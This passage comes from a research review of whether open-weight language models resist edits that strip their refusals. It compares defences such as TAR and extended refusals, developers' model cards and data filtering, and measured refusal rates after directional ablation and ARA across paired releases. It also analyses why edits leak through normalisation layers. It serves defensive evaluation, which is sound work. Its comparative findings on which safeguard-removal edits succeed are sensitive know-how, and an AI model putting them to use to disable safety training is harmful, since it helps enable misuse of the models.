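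*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports that conclusion with tests that include a newer model. It covers Llama 3.2 1B with a self-destructive safeguard, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety pre-training, and Qwen3.5 9B. It reports that safeguards against harmful fine-tuning remained brittle when attackers removed refusal from the activations or combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling.

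### How small changes reverse a result

Defences built to resist fine-tuning have also failed against it after minor changes to the test. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR and reported that attackers could not remove its safeguards even with hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Another defence, RepNoise, pushes a model's activations on harmful material towards random noise. Its developers found that a defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

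Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-ran these evaluations on the developers' released models. For RepNoise, they kept the original code, data, settings and harm classifier, and changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled. The original code had kept the order fixed, so every run was identical. Allowing random variation between runs was enough to make both defences fail. Other small changes, to the training software, the attack settings or the format of the test prompts, could also greatly weaken the apparent protection.

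Qi and colleagues say such defences may still make attacks harder, but they want developers to claim only what they have tested. They compare this with the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating is useful even though it certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied stronger tests to 21 open-weight models. They used nine attacks, mostly forms of fine-tuning, and tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They then kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, an attack could score well by producing a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help. Qwen3 8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the only goal was to maximise harm.

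All 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. Five were defended versions of Llama 3 8B, including ReFAT, RR, LAT and TAR, with weights from the defences' developers. TAR lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, but it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Roughly 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

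The nine attacks don't include directional ablation, so these results don't establish how ReFAT's original weights would respond to it. How well a defence performs can depend heavily on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings against a fine-tuning attack weakened by using less training and much less harmful data. On Qwen3 8B, this lowered the harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no setting of Booster or TAR kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models tested.

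An attacker can apply directional ablation in many slightly different ways, so test results can depend on which versions are tried. When Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM, a randomly chosen version of the edit succeeded on an average of 4% of BeaverTails prompts. A version chosen for its performance on separate prompts succeeded on 58%. For 73% of prompts, at least one of 96 versions worked. Testing a single random version could therefore have made SEAM look like an effective defence against ablation.

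## What developers say they have built into their releases

The documents that companies publish with a model's weights are the first place to check whether they have built in one of these defences. Companies usually publish a model card (a short description of the model and its testing) and sometimes a longer technical report.

### Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Inkling

Google DeepMind's model card for the largest Gemma 4 model, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists filters that removed child sexual abuse material, some personal information and unsafe text from the training data. Google also reports that Gemma 4 broke its content rules less often than earlier Gemma models. The card mentions no defence against weight edits and gives no results for an edited model.

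The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says post-training was similar to Gemma 3's, apart from a new mode in which the model reasons before it answers. It mentions "train-time mitigations" but doesn't describe them. They could in principle include a defence, but their stated purpose is to keep the model's answers within Google's content policies, which cover things like hate speech and dangerous instructions. Gemma 4 also goes through the same safety evaluations as Gemini, Google's closed model. Outsiders can't edit Gemini's weights, so there is no obvious reason for tests made for Gemini to include an edited model.

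OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, together with a study of the worst harm people could do with them. The study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), describes how OpenAI cut back the biology in the pre-training data and trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, followed in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports tests of "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. It advises anyone who deploys Inkling to add separate moderation software rather than rely on the model's refusals alone.

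The table summarises the Gemma 4 and Inkling cards and the gpt-oss study.

| Release | Safety measures described | Defence against weight edits | Tests on an altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Data filtering, unspecified training measures, content tests | None named | None reported |
| gpt-oss | Refusal training, less biology in the data | None named | Yes, after harmful fine-tuning |
| Inkling | Data filtering, unspecified mitigations, advice to add moderation | None named | Yes, with refusals suppressed |

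Most of the safety scores that developers publish measure refusal in the unedited model. The Inkling card, for example, compares six open-weight models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and all six score between 98.5% and 99.8%. These scores are too close together and too near the maximum to predict which model would still refuse most often after an edit.

Alibaba's Qwen team used similar measures in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The team gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model extra safety training by reinforcement learning, then used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts to check how safe its answers were and how often it refused. This was an experiment on an older, small model, so it is weak evidence of how Alibaba trained Qwen3.8. Three releases are also too few to represent the whole industry, and Alibaba, Mistral AI or another developer may have done something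 different.

### Olmo 3.1's public training record

Ai2's Olmo models are the best place to look for an unannounced defence, because outsiders can inspect the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages of post-training for the family's reasoning models. The first is supervised fine-tuning on example answers with long written-out reasoning. The second is direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better answer in each pair it is shown. The third is reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Ai2 lists mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation among the abilities it wanted to improve.

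Nothing in that outline involves removing a refusal direction during training or protecting the weights from edits, but it could easily leave out a defence as quick to train as DeepRefusal.

Where a defence would show up depends on how it works. Extended refusals and varied opening words would be visible in the training data, both in the fine-tuning examples and in the preferred answers of the second stage. Anyone could measure the variation in opening words with Labunets's stable rank.

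A method like ReFAT would leave no such trace in the training data, because its examples are ordinary harmful prompts with ordinary refusals and the training code removes the direction. Someone checking for it would have to read the code that Ai2 ran. A direct edit to the weights, such as AMRA, would appear in neither the data nor the training code, but it would show as an unexplained difference between the last training checkpoint and the published weights.

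It is still an open question whether Olmo 3.1's refusals are more varied than OLMo 2's. Counting the different refusal openings in the fine-tuning data would be only a first step towards an answer, because later training stages can change how a model words its refusals.

### Filtering removes knowledge and leaves refusal alone

Google, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab all say that they filter training data, partly for safety. This offers some protection, because if a model never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusal direction doesn't supply the missing knowledge. But ablation can still remove the model's refusals, as it could in the model trained only on safe text in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining*.

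In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering training data keeps a model from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the data, so any difference between the models had to come from the filter.

Their filter had two stages:

1. A list of about 6,000 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks. That covered about 92% of the pre-training documents.
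2. A small classifier, which read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the list flagged. A milder version used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged in the last 50 billion tokens of training. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of background knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored close to chance, and their general abilities were about the same as the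 unfiltered model's.

The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models learned some of it but still scored below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, which is applied to a finished model, did far worse. Its protection disappeared after a little fine-tuning, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

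When the researchers put the relevant paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied text in the prompt. An attack that altered the models' activations was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice version of the test, but not on the other version. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

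The filtering experiments described in EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* did not test directional ablation, because the models had no instruction tuning and so no trained refusal to remove. The results are relevant to what someone would get after a successful ablation, and only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. EleutherAI notes that filtering seems to work for biological risks but not for toxic language. Filtering probably wouldn't prevent phishing either, since a model that can write a polite email to a customer can probably write a phishing email too.

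It is also hard to know how much commercial filters achieve. According to EleutherAI, no company that reports filtering for safety explains its method, how much it removed or precisely what difference it made. OpenAI is a partial exception. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and did the same with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had this cut. The two then did about equally well on biology, so halving those datasets seems to have made little difference. This is compatible with the results of *Deep Ignorance*, because the filter there tried to remove the subject altogether.

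Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model as an open research question. A capable enough model might work out the missing knowledge by general reasoning, and dangerous knowledge may overlap too much with ordinary technical knowledge to be separated cleanly.

### Measuring what a stripped model can do

In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assume that attackers will succeed in removing refusals. They criticise the developers of earlier open-weight models, including the first Gemma, for estimating harm by how often the released model refuses. They wanted to know how dangerous a skilled team with millions of dollars to spend on computing could make gpt-oss.

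OpenAI first gave the larger gpt-oss model extra reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. With only mild tuning of the training settings, this brought the refusal rate close to 0% without lowering the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. For biology, OpenAI also trained the model to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 hacking challenges.

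OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, then one of its strongest closed models, which it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. It was also slightly ahead of the best open-weight models of the time on some biology tests. The cybersecurity training barely improved its results, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. The comparison used models from mid-2025, and stronger open-weight models have appeared since.

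Thinking Machines Lab ran its own safety tests on Inkling, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst-case abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Such studies estimate how much harm a model could do without refusals. They don't measure how hard the refusals are to remove, as a resistance test does. A developer can therefore get a reassuring result for a model that has no defence at all, provided the model isn't very capable. The reassurance is also relative, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could still lead to a high level of risk.

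The studies do give indirect evidence about defences, however. Wallace and colleagues write that safe open releases will probably need new approaches, such as methods that prevent users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. They would be unlikely to write that if gpt-oss already had an effective method of this kind. Their remark concerns fine-tuning, so gpt-oss could still have a narrower defence against ablation, but the description of its safety training contains no hint of one.

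The evidence on Inkling is more direct. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company calls refusal safeguards shallow and cites Arditi and colleagues' finding that removing a single direction can disable them, so it knew about directional ablation. It proposed reducing a model's dangerous knowledge and widening access in stages, starting with a hosted version that it can monitor. It didn't claim to have made refusal harder to remove.

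### A vendor's claim that nobody has deployed the defences

*One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026), a March 2026 paper from the AI security vendor Alice, states outright that two such defences, extended refusals and TAR, "are not yet deployed in the models we tested". Those models were Gemma 3 12B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

Orr gives no source for the statement. The paper cites no developer on the point and doesn't examine any training data, but it does report test results. Before directional ablation, the five models together refused 94.2% of 110 direct requests for harmful help. Afterwards they complied with 98.0%. Nemotron went from refusing every request to complying with every one.

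These results support part of the claim. In Abu Shairah and colleagues' tests, models trained on extended refusals still refused over 90% of harmful questions after ablation, so a model that then complies with nearly everything almost certainly hasn't had effective training of that kind. Llama 3.1 also came out in 2024, a year before the extended-refusal paper. The results are much weaker evidence about TAR, because ablation has often defeated it and a model could have had that training and still complied.

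The statement is therefore probably right about these five models, but it is an inference from their behaviour. It doesn't cover later releases such as Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3.8. Young tested these, and some kept more refusals than their predecessors.

### What silence proves

If a model card doesn't mention a defence, how much less likely is it that the model has one? That depends on how often a developer with a defence would mention it. Suppose that, before reading the card, one put the chance of a defence at 20%, and that half of all developers with a defence would disclose it. The chance after finding no mention is

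0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

If nine in ten developers would disclose a defence, the chance that a release has an undisclosed one falls to about 2%, but if only one in ten would, it falls only to 18%. These numbers are invented to show why developers' reasons for not disclosing matter.

Developers have several reasons not to disclose their defences. Some defences work better if attackers don't know about them. DDO, for example, lost much of its effect against an attacker who adapted to its decoys. Companies also keep their training methods from competitors, and EleutherAI says the risk of copyright lawsuits discourages them from describing their pre-training data. A public claim of resistance also invites people to disprove it, as happened to TAR and RepNoise.

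Developers also have reasons to announce a defence. A working one would help a company answer critics of open-weight releases, and regulators might look on it favourably. Most of the published defences don't depend on secrecy, at least in principle, and their inventors described them in full. A company could also say that it had trained against ablation without publishing the details. At least one developer with a strong defence would probably have announced it, but it is much less likely that every developer with a weak or experimental one would have.

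So a developer's failure to mention a defence is moderate evidence against a strong one and poor evidence against a minor one, and it is the weakest part of the case. For gpt-oss and Inkling, the developers' own remarks that refusals can be removed are better evidence than what their documents omit. For Gemma 4, there is only the unexplained phrase about mitigations.

### Hadley's proposal for testing before release

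A developer could settle much of this by trying to remove its own model's refusals and publishing the result. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), published in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, calls for every developer that publishes frontier weights to do this before release. Hadley argues that if the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, the developer should consider a controlled release or none at all.

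The proposal follows a pilot study in which Hadley's organisation put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. About a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave real help beyond what a web search would find. Two were versions of models that other people had stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Hadley supports open-weight releases in general and thinks a competent team could find out within weeks whether a frontier model resists having its refusals removed.

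Hadley was looking for a published test of this kind in July 2026 and was not aware of one for any major open-weight release. However, Hadley uses "abliteration" for any removal of a model's ability to refuse, including by fine-tuning. By that definition, OpenAI had come close to publishing such a test a year earlier, when it trained the refusals out of gpt-oss and reported that almost none remained. OpenAI didn't report how much effort a less skilled attacker would need, or try directional ablation. Hadley's statement still holds for tests of those two things, at least in the documents discussed here.

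The proposal also does not specify how hard a developer should try to break its own defence. A developer that tried only a single random version of the edit could honestly report a low attack success rate even if the defence were weak, as the SEAM results showed. For a published test to be useful, the developer would have to state the baseline refusal rate, which kinds of edit it tried, how many versions of each, and how much damage to the model it allowed.

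## Whether newer releases keep more refusal after the same edit

Outsiders have the same weights as developers, so they can run part of the test that Hadley wants from developers. Young ran that part on ten models to find out whether newer releases keep more of their refusals than older ones after the same edit.

### Ten models under the same budget

Young paired older models with newer ones from the same family, released 9 to 23 months later. The four main pairs are from Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemma), Ai2 (OLMo) and Mistral AI (Mistral Small), with 22 to 32 billion parameters per model. A fifth pair is two small Qwen models, of which the newer has fewer parameters.

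Each model in the main pairs was edited with ARA and three direction-based methods: the plain difference-in-means edit, a refined version meant to do less damage to other abilities, and an edit that removes several directions at once. The small pair was also edited with a fourth direction-based method, which searches for the part of the refusal signal that later layers use.

For each combination of model and method, an automated search tried 100 versions of the edit. The study kept the version that left the fewest refusals on a set of practice prompts, as long as its KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts was at most 0.1. Each model therefore faced the same number of attempts and the same limit on damage.

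The final scores come from 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used. Of these, 44 closely matched prompts in the search's collection, but excluding them changed no result by more than 1.9 points. Each model answered every prompt once, with written-out reasoning switched off, and a judge called WildGuard labelled the answers.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that the older and newer models refused, with the change in percentage points in brackets. The third column averages the direction-based methods. Because of rounding, some changes differ by 0.1 from the difference between the percentages shown.

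| Release pair | Before any edit | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | 76.8 → 89.9 (+13.1) | 31.3 → 42.1 (+10.7) | 6.1 → 40.4 (+34.4) |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 → 89.3 (+1.0) | 61.4 → 66.1 (+4.7) | 26.6 → 0.6 (−26.0) |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2 → 84.1 (+0.8) | 21.5 → 58.3 (+36.9) | 13.3 → 10.8 (−2.5) |
| Mistral Small 22B → Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 55.7 → 73.6 (+17.9) | 14.5 → 13.2 (−1.2) | 4.9 → 4.2 (−0.7) |
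| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | 72.1 → 88.5 (+16.4) | 24.8 → 42.1 (+17.3) | 4.7 → 18.9 (+14.2) |

Newer models did not consistently keep more refusals after the same edit. The changes in the last two columns range from −26.0 to +36.9 points, and the newer model did not keep more refusals under every method in any of the four main pairs. The average change after direction-based edits in those pairs was +12.8 points, but the 95% interval runs from −13.9 to +39.5 because there are only four pairs and their results vary so much.

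Most of the individual changes are also uncertain, because the study ran each search in the main pairs only once. Young estimated in two ways how much the results would vary if the searches were repeated. Of the ten changes after editing, only OLMo's 36.9-point increase was larger than that variation by both estimates. Even that increase would not exceed the variation if the variation is at the top of its plausible range.

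### When a higher baseline looks like resistance

In the larger Qwen pair, direction-based edits lowered refusal by 47.8 percentage points in Qwen3.8 and 45.5 in Qwen2.5, so by this measure the newer model was, if anything, slightly easier to edit. Qwen3.8 still refused more prompts after the edits (42.1%, compared with 31.3% for Qwen2.5), but it had also refused more before them. The table needs its second column because the post-edit rates alone would suggest that Alibaba had made refusal harder to remove.

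The two Mistral models are a more extreme case. The newer one's refusal rate was 17.9 points higher than its predecessor's before the edit and 1.2 points lower after it. Mistral AI had made the newer model refuse more harmful requests, but the edit removed those extra refusals along with the rest.

However, subtracting the baseline can make a newer model look much easier to edit when the edit worked equally well on both models, if the newer one refused more to begin with. Suppose an edit removes 95% of refusals from both models in a pair. The older model goes from refusing 60 of 100 prompts to refusing 3, and the newer one goes from 80 to 4. Residual refusal is 1 point higher in the newer model and baseline refusal is 20 points higher, so the adjusted change is −19 points. This effect probably accounts for much of Mistral Small's adjusted change of −19.2 points after direction-based edits.

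Young therefore also calculated the share of each model's original refusals that survived. After direction-based edits, this share was 43.4 percentage points higher in the newer OLMo model than in the older one, and 13.5 points higher in the newer of the small Qwen models. In the other three pairs, the change was between −6.6 and +6.0 points. Only the OLMo change was larger than the estimated variation between runs.

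Baseline refusal doesn't fully explain the larger Qwen pair's result under ARA, where residual refusal rose by 34.4 points and baseline refusal by 13.1. The 34.4-point increase should also be treated with caution, because someone else's published ARA edit of Qwen3.8 left residual refusal of 26.4% on the same prompts, rather than 40.4%. With that edit, the increase would be about 20 points, of which the baseline could account for 13.

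The result also depends heavily on how much damage to the model the attacker accepts. At a KL limit of 0.1, the best ARA edit of Qwen3.8 left 63 refusals on the 100 practice prompts, and at a limit of 0.2 it left 21. The same change in limit only reduced Qwen2.5's refusals from 10 to 8. Removing refusals with ARA may therefore damage Qwen3.8 more than Qwen2.5, but an attacker who accepts that damage may still be able to remove most of them.

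### OLMo, where the increase survived the checks

The two OLMo models refused almost the same share of prompts before editing, so the baseline can't be responsible for the difference afterwards. All three direction-based methods left more refusals on the newer model:

| Method | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference in means | 33.5% | 68.3% |
| Refined single direction | 3.6% | 65.0% |
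| Several directions | 27.3% | 41.7% |
| ARA | 13.3% | 10.8% |

The judge, WildGuard, might be less reliable for the two OLMo models than for others, because its developer, Ai2, also trained both of them on prompts from WildGuard's training data. With a second judge, made by the Qwen team, the average increase was 32.3 points instead of 36.9. Young also corrected the refined method for an architectural feature that weakens it on both OLMo models. This correction reduced the method's increase only from 61.4 to 57.0 points.

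The methods also ranked differently on the two models. The refined single-direction edit left far fewer refusals than the several-direction edit on OLMo 2, but the several-direction edit did better on Olmo 3.1. This would fit Young's suggestion that more varied refusal openings made Olmo 3.1 harder to edit, but each figure comes from a single search.

OLMo is also the pair that best fits the claim by ARA's developer that directional ablation does badly on the latest models while ARA still works. Gemma fits it only partly, because the direction-based edits worked poorly on both Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, leaving more than 60% of refusals, while ARA left 26.6% on Gemma 2 and almost none on Gemma 4. Mistral Small shows no difference between the two kinds of edit. In the larger Qwen pair, ARA lost more of its effect than the direction-based methods did, but the difference is within the variation between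 runs.

The developer's complaint is easier to understand if it refers to the plain difference-in-means edit. Under the study's limits, that edit left 68.3% refusal on Olmo 3.1, 74.3% on Qwen3.8 and 90.1% on Gemma 4, so somebody who tried only that method on new models might suspect a defence. But it also left 73.8% on the older Gemma 2, and the refined version left only 14.0% on Qwen3.8. Much of the apparent change in the models may therefore be a weakness of the plain method.

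### How the choice of prompts changes the answer

Of the 972 test prompts, 772 come from four public benchmarks. The other 200 ask for malicious code and come from a collection that Young helped compile. The changes from the older to the newer model are quite different for the two groups, as the table shows (in percentage points).

| Pair | Baseline, public prompts | Baseline, code prompts | Direction-based edits, public prompts | Direction-based edits, code prompts |
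|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +5.3 | +43.2 | +11.0 | +9.4 |
| Gemma | −5.7 | +27.0 | −6.8 | +49.3 |
| OLMo | −0.3 | +5.0 | +45.2 | +4.8 |
| Mistral Small | +20.5 | +8.0 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| Small Qwen pair | +9.5 | +43.0 | +20.2 | +5.9 |

Before editing, the newer model in every pair refused more requests for malicious code, by up to 43 points. On the public prompts, two of the five newer models refused slightly less than their predecessors.

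Gemma is the clearest example of why this matters. The 4.7-point increase after direction-based edits is a weighted average of two opposite changes:

(772 × −6.8 + 200 × 49.3) / 972 ≈ 4.7

After editing, Gemma 4 kept fewer refusals than Gemma 2 on the public benchmarks but far more on the code prompts, so the result depends on which prompts are used. Part of the increase on the code prompts reflects the baseline, since Gemma 4 refused 27.0 points more of them before editing, but about 22 points remain after subtracting that difference.

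The Gemma average also depends on one edit that didn't reduce refusal. The plain difference-in-means edit left Gemma 4 refusing 90.1% of the prompts, slightly more than the 89.3% it refused before the edit. Without that method, the average change for Gemma is −1.1 points instead of +4.7.

In the larger Qwen pair, splitting the results by prompt set somewhat weakens the argument about baselines. On the code prompts, baseline refusal rose by 43.2 points and residual refusal by only 9.4, so the edits removed most of the newer model's extra refusals. On the public prompts, baseline refusal rose by 5.3 points and residual refusal by 11.0. The baseline accounts for only about half of the increase in residual refusal there, and the rest could be slight resistance to the edit or chance.

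OLMo's increase is almost entirely on the public prompts. The small change on the code prompts isn't evidence against an increase, because several of the edited models refused hardly any of those prompts, which leaves little room for a difference.

Both groups of prompts have weaknesses. The public benchmarks all appeared before the oldest model in the study, so any of the ten models could have trained on them. The code collection, from May 2026, is newer than every model except Qwen3.8, but it covers a single subject and one researcher's group chose its contents.

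### Fewer refusals do not always mean more harmful answers

An edited model that doesn't refuse may still give a harmless or useless answer. Young checked this with a classifier that rates whether an answer helps with the harmful request. In the main pairs, the classifier rated about three quarters of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful.

After the refined single-direction edit, Qwen3.8 refused more prompts than Qwen2.5 (14.0% against 3.9%) and gave far fewer harmful answers (48.6% against 85.3%). Harmful answers fell by much more than refusals rose, and more than a third of Qwen3.8's answers were apparently neither refusals nor harmful. After the same edit, Gemma 4 refused fewer prompts than Gemma 2 but also gave fewer harmful answers (31.6% against 45.5%).

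This could mean that some newer models have ways of avoiding harm that a count of refusals misses, such as answering only the safe part of a request. It could also be an effect of the test, which cut off every answer after 512 tokens. A long answer may not have reached its harmful part by then. Even the unedited Qwen3.8 hit that limit in 37% of its answers to the full set of harmful and harmless test prompts.

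By this measure, the newer model did better in 11 of the 16 comparisons in the main pairs, compared with 8 when counting refusals. But the newer models also gave fewer harmful answers before editing. Once Young adjusted for that, the average difference across the four pairs under direction-based edits was close to zero, as it was for refusals.

### Publicly available edits left far fewer refusals

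People regularly publish edited copies of open-weight models. Young tested eight of these copies the same way, covering five of the ten models. Four refused less than the study's own best edit of the same model. On Qwen3.8, a public edit left a refusal rate of 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for the study's best edit. On Olmo 3.1, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%.

These four public edits changed the models more than the study's own edits did, measured by how well each edited model predicts the original's answers to harmless prompts. But average scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and coding fell by less than one point.

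The residual refusal rates in the study come from one search, with 100 attempts and a fairly strict limit on damage, so they are not a limit on what an attacker can do. A typical direction-based search took 18 minutes on a single data-centre processor, and an ARA search took 81 minutes. An attacker who wants a model without refusals can search longer, accept more damage, or download a copy that somebody else has already edited.

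Refusal rates differ much less between models when we compare the most effective edit for each, whether from the study or from the public copies. These edits reduced refusal to 0.6% on Gemma 4, 0.7% on Olmo 3.1, 1.4% on Qwen3.8 and about 4% on Mistral Small 3.2. If any of these releases contains a built-in defence, at least one edit tried by November 2026 still worked against it. The defence might still make removing refusal slower or more damaging, which is roughly what the Olmo results show for direction-based methods.

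### Susceptibility across 24 models

Five pairs are too few to show which features make a model resistant. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) looked for such features by applying one direction-based edit to 24 open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. The researchers, from Cracken AI, wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking tests but still refuse other harmful requests, so they estimated the refusal direction from cybersecurity prompts alone. They then counted refusals on 360 harmful prompts from public benchmarks.

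Model size did not predict how much refusal a model lost. Kimi K2, the largest model, lost 22.8 points, while Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, lost none. Losses also varied widely within the Qwen3 family. Qwen3 8B lost 38.9 points, but Qwen3 14B, which had also kept its refusals in Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, lost only 1.4.

The method of safety training was the best predictor, followed by architecture. Models trained with direct preference optimisation lost the most, a median of about 30 points. Hadetskyi and colleagues report a typical loss of 5 to 8 points for models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The two Mistral models, whose safety training is undisclosed, lost less than 1 point.

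This is weaker evidence about training methods than it seems, because nearly every training method in the paper's list of models appears under only one developer. For example, only Alibaba's models are labelled GRPO, and only Google's are labelled with Google's own method. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a training method from the effects of everything else a developer does differently. The pattern is also inconsistent within a method, since Qwen3 8B had GRPO training and was among the most susceptible models. Ai2's published recipe for Olmo 3 includes direct preference optimisation, which should make a model easy to edit by this account, yet Olmo 3.1 showed the clearest resistance to direction-based methods in Young's study.

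The scores also reflect both a model's resistance to the edit and how much it refused beforehand. Hadetskyi and colleagues measured how many points of refusal each model lost, and a model that refuses little from the start can't lose many. They note that the smallest Qwen3 model was not very safe before the edit.

A narrow estimate of the refusal direction, like those that removed few refusals in Joad and colleagues' tests, may explain some of the apparent resistance. Results for Mistral Small provide some evidence for this. In the 24-model study, the edit lowered refusal by less than one point in the 24-billion-parameter version, apparently 3.1. Young's direction-based edits lowered refusal in version 3.2, which has the same number of parameters, from 73.6% to between 4.0% and 28.5%. Mistral AI may have changed something between the two versions, but the difference between the edits more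 likely explains the results.

Even for a single model, Kimi K2, the edit's effect varied widely with the test prompts. The edit lowered refusal from 100% to 7% on the researchers' own cybersecurity prompts, but only from 88% to 51% on cybercrime prompts from the public benchmarks. Hadetskyi and colleagues observed that the edited model complied less readily the further a request was from the prompts they had used to estimate the direction.

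The study did not pair old and new releases, and its few comparisons within families gave mixed results. Llama 3.1 8B was in the most susceptible group, while one Llama 4 model was in the middle group and the other in the resistant group. DeepSeek V3 and the much smaller DeepSeek V2 Lite were both in the most susceptible group. The Llama models differ in size and architecture as well as age, so the difference between them is weak evidence of a trend.

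Refusal rates can't show whether a developer built in a defence on purpose, even if no tool can remove a model's refusals. The Mistral models are the most obvious ones to suspect, because they barely responded to the edit and nobody outside the company knows how it trained them for safety. But Hadetskyi and colleagues report that other tools can remove refusals from the models that resisted their edit, including Mistral Large.

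## Reasons other than a defence why an edit may fail

Young's clearest result was that Olmo 3.1 32B still refused far more often than OLMo 2 32B after direction-based edits, although both had refused about equally often beforehand. Several features of a model or of the edit could produce such a result without any defence. These explanations predict different results, but researchers have tested only some of them on current releases.

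### Normalisation after a layer's output

The weight edit stops each matrix from writing along the refusal direction r. That is enough if the matrix's output is added directly to the residual stream. In Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, the output first goes through a normalisation step. This step divides the vector by its root mean square, which changes only its length, and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. Unequal gains change the vector's direction, which can bring back some of the component along r that the edit removed.

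Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8), the output on a harmful prompt is (0, 5), and the gains are 1 and 2. Leaving the division aside, the unedited model adds (0, 10) to the stream, which has a component of 8 along r. The edit changes the output to

(0, 5) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.4, 1.8)

This vector has no component along r, because 0.6 × (−2.4) + 0.8 × 1.8 = 0. But the gains turn it into (−2.4, 3.6), whose component along r is 0.6 × (−2.4) + 0.8 × 3.6 = 1.44, so almost a fifth of the signal survives. If both gains were 2, the result would be (−4.8, 3.6), and its component along r would still be zero. The component would also stay zero if r were (1, 0), but real refusal directions involve many coordinates.

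If this leak matters, correcting for the gains should let an edit remove more refusals. Both models in each of the Gemma and OLMo pairs have this design, so the leak can explain a difference within a pair only if it is larger in the newer model.

Young tested this by repeating the refined single-direction edit on all four models with such a correction:

| Model | Residual refusal, uncorrected | Change after correction (points) |
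|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 45.2% | −4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40.4% | −19.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 3.6% | −3.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 65.0% | −7.5 |

The correction helped on every model, and more on the newer one in each pair, so the leak seems to make newer models look more resistant. On Gemma 4, the leak may account for about half of the refusals that remained after the refined edit. But the corrected edit also lowered Gemma 4's average score on five capability tests by 21.4 points, and its score on one of them, the coding test HumanEval, fell by 53.0 points. Some of the 19.9-point drop in refusal may come from that damage.

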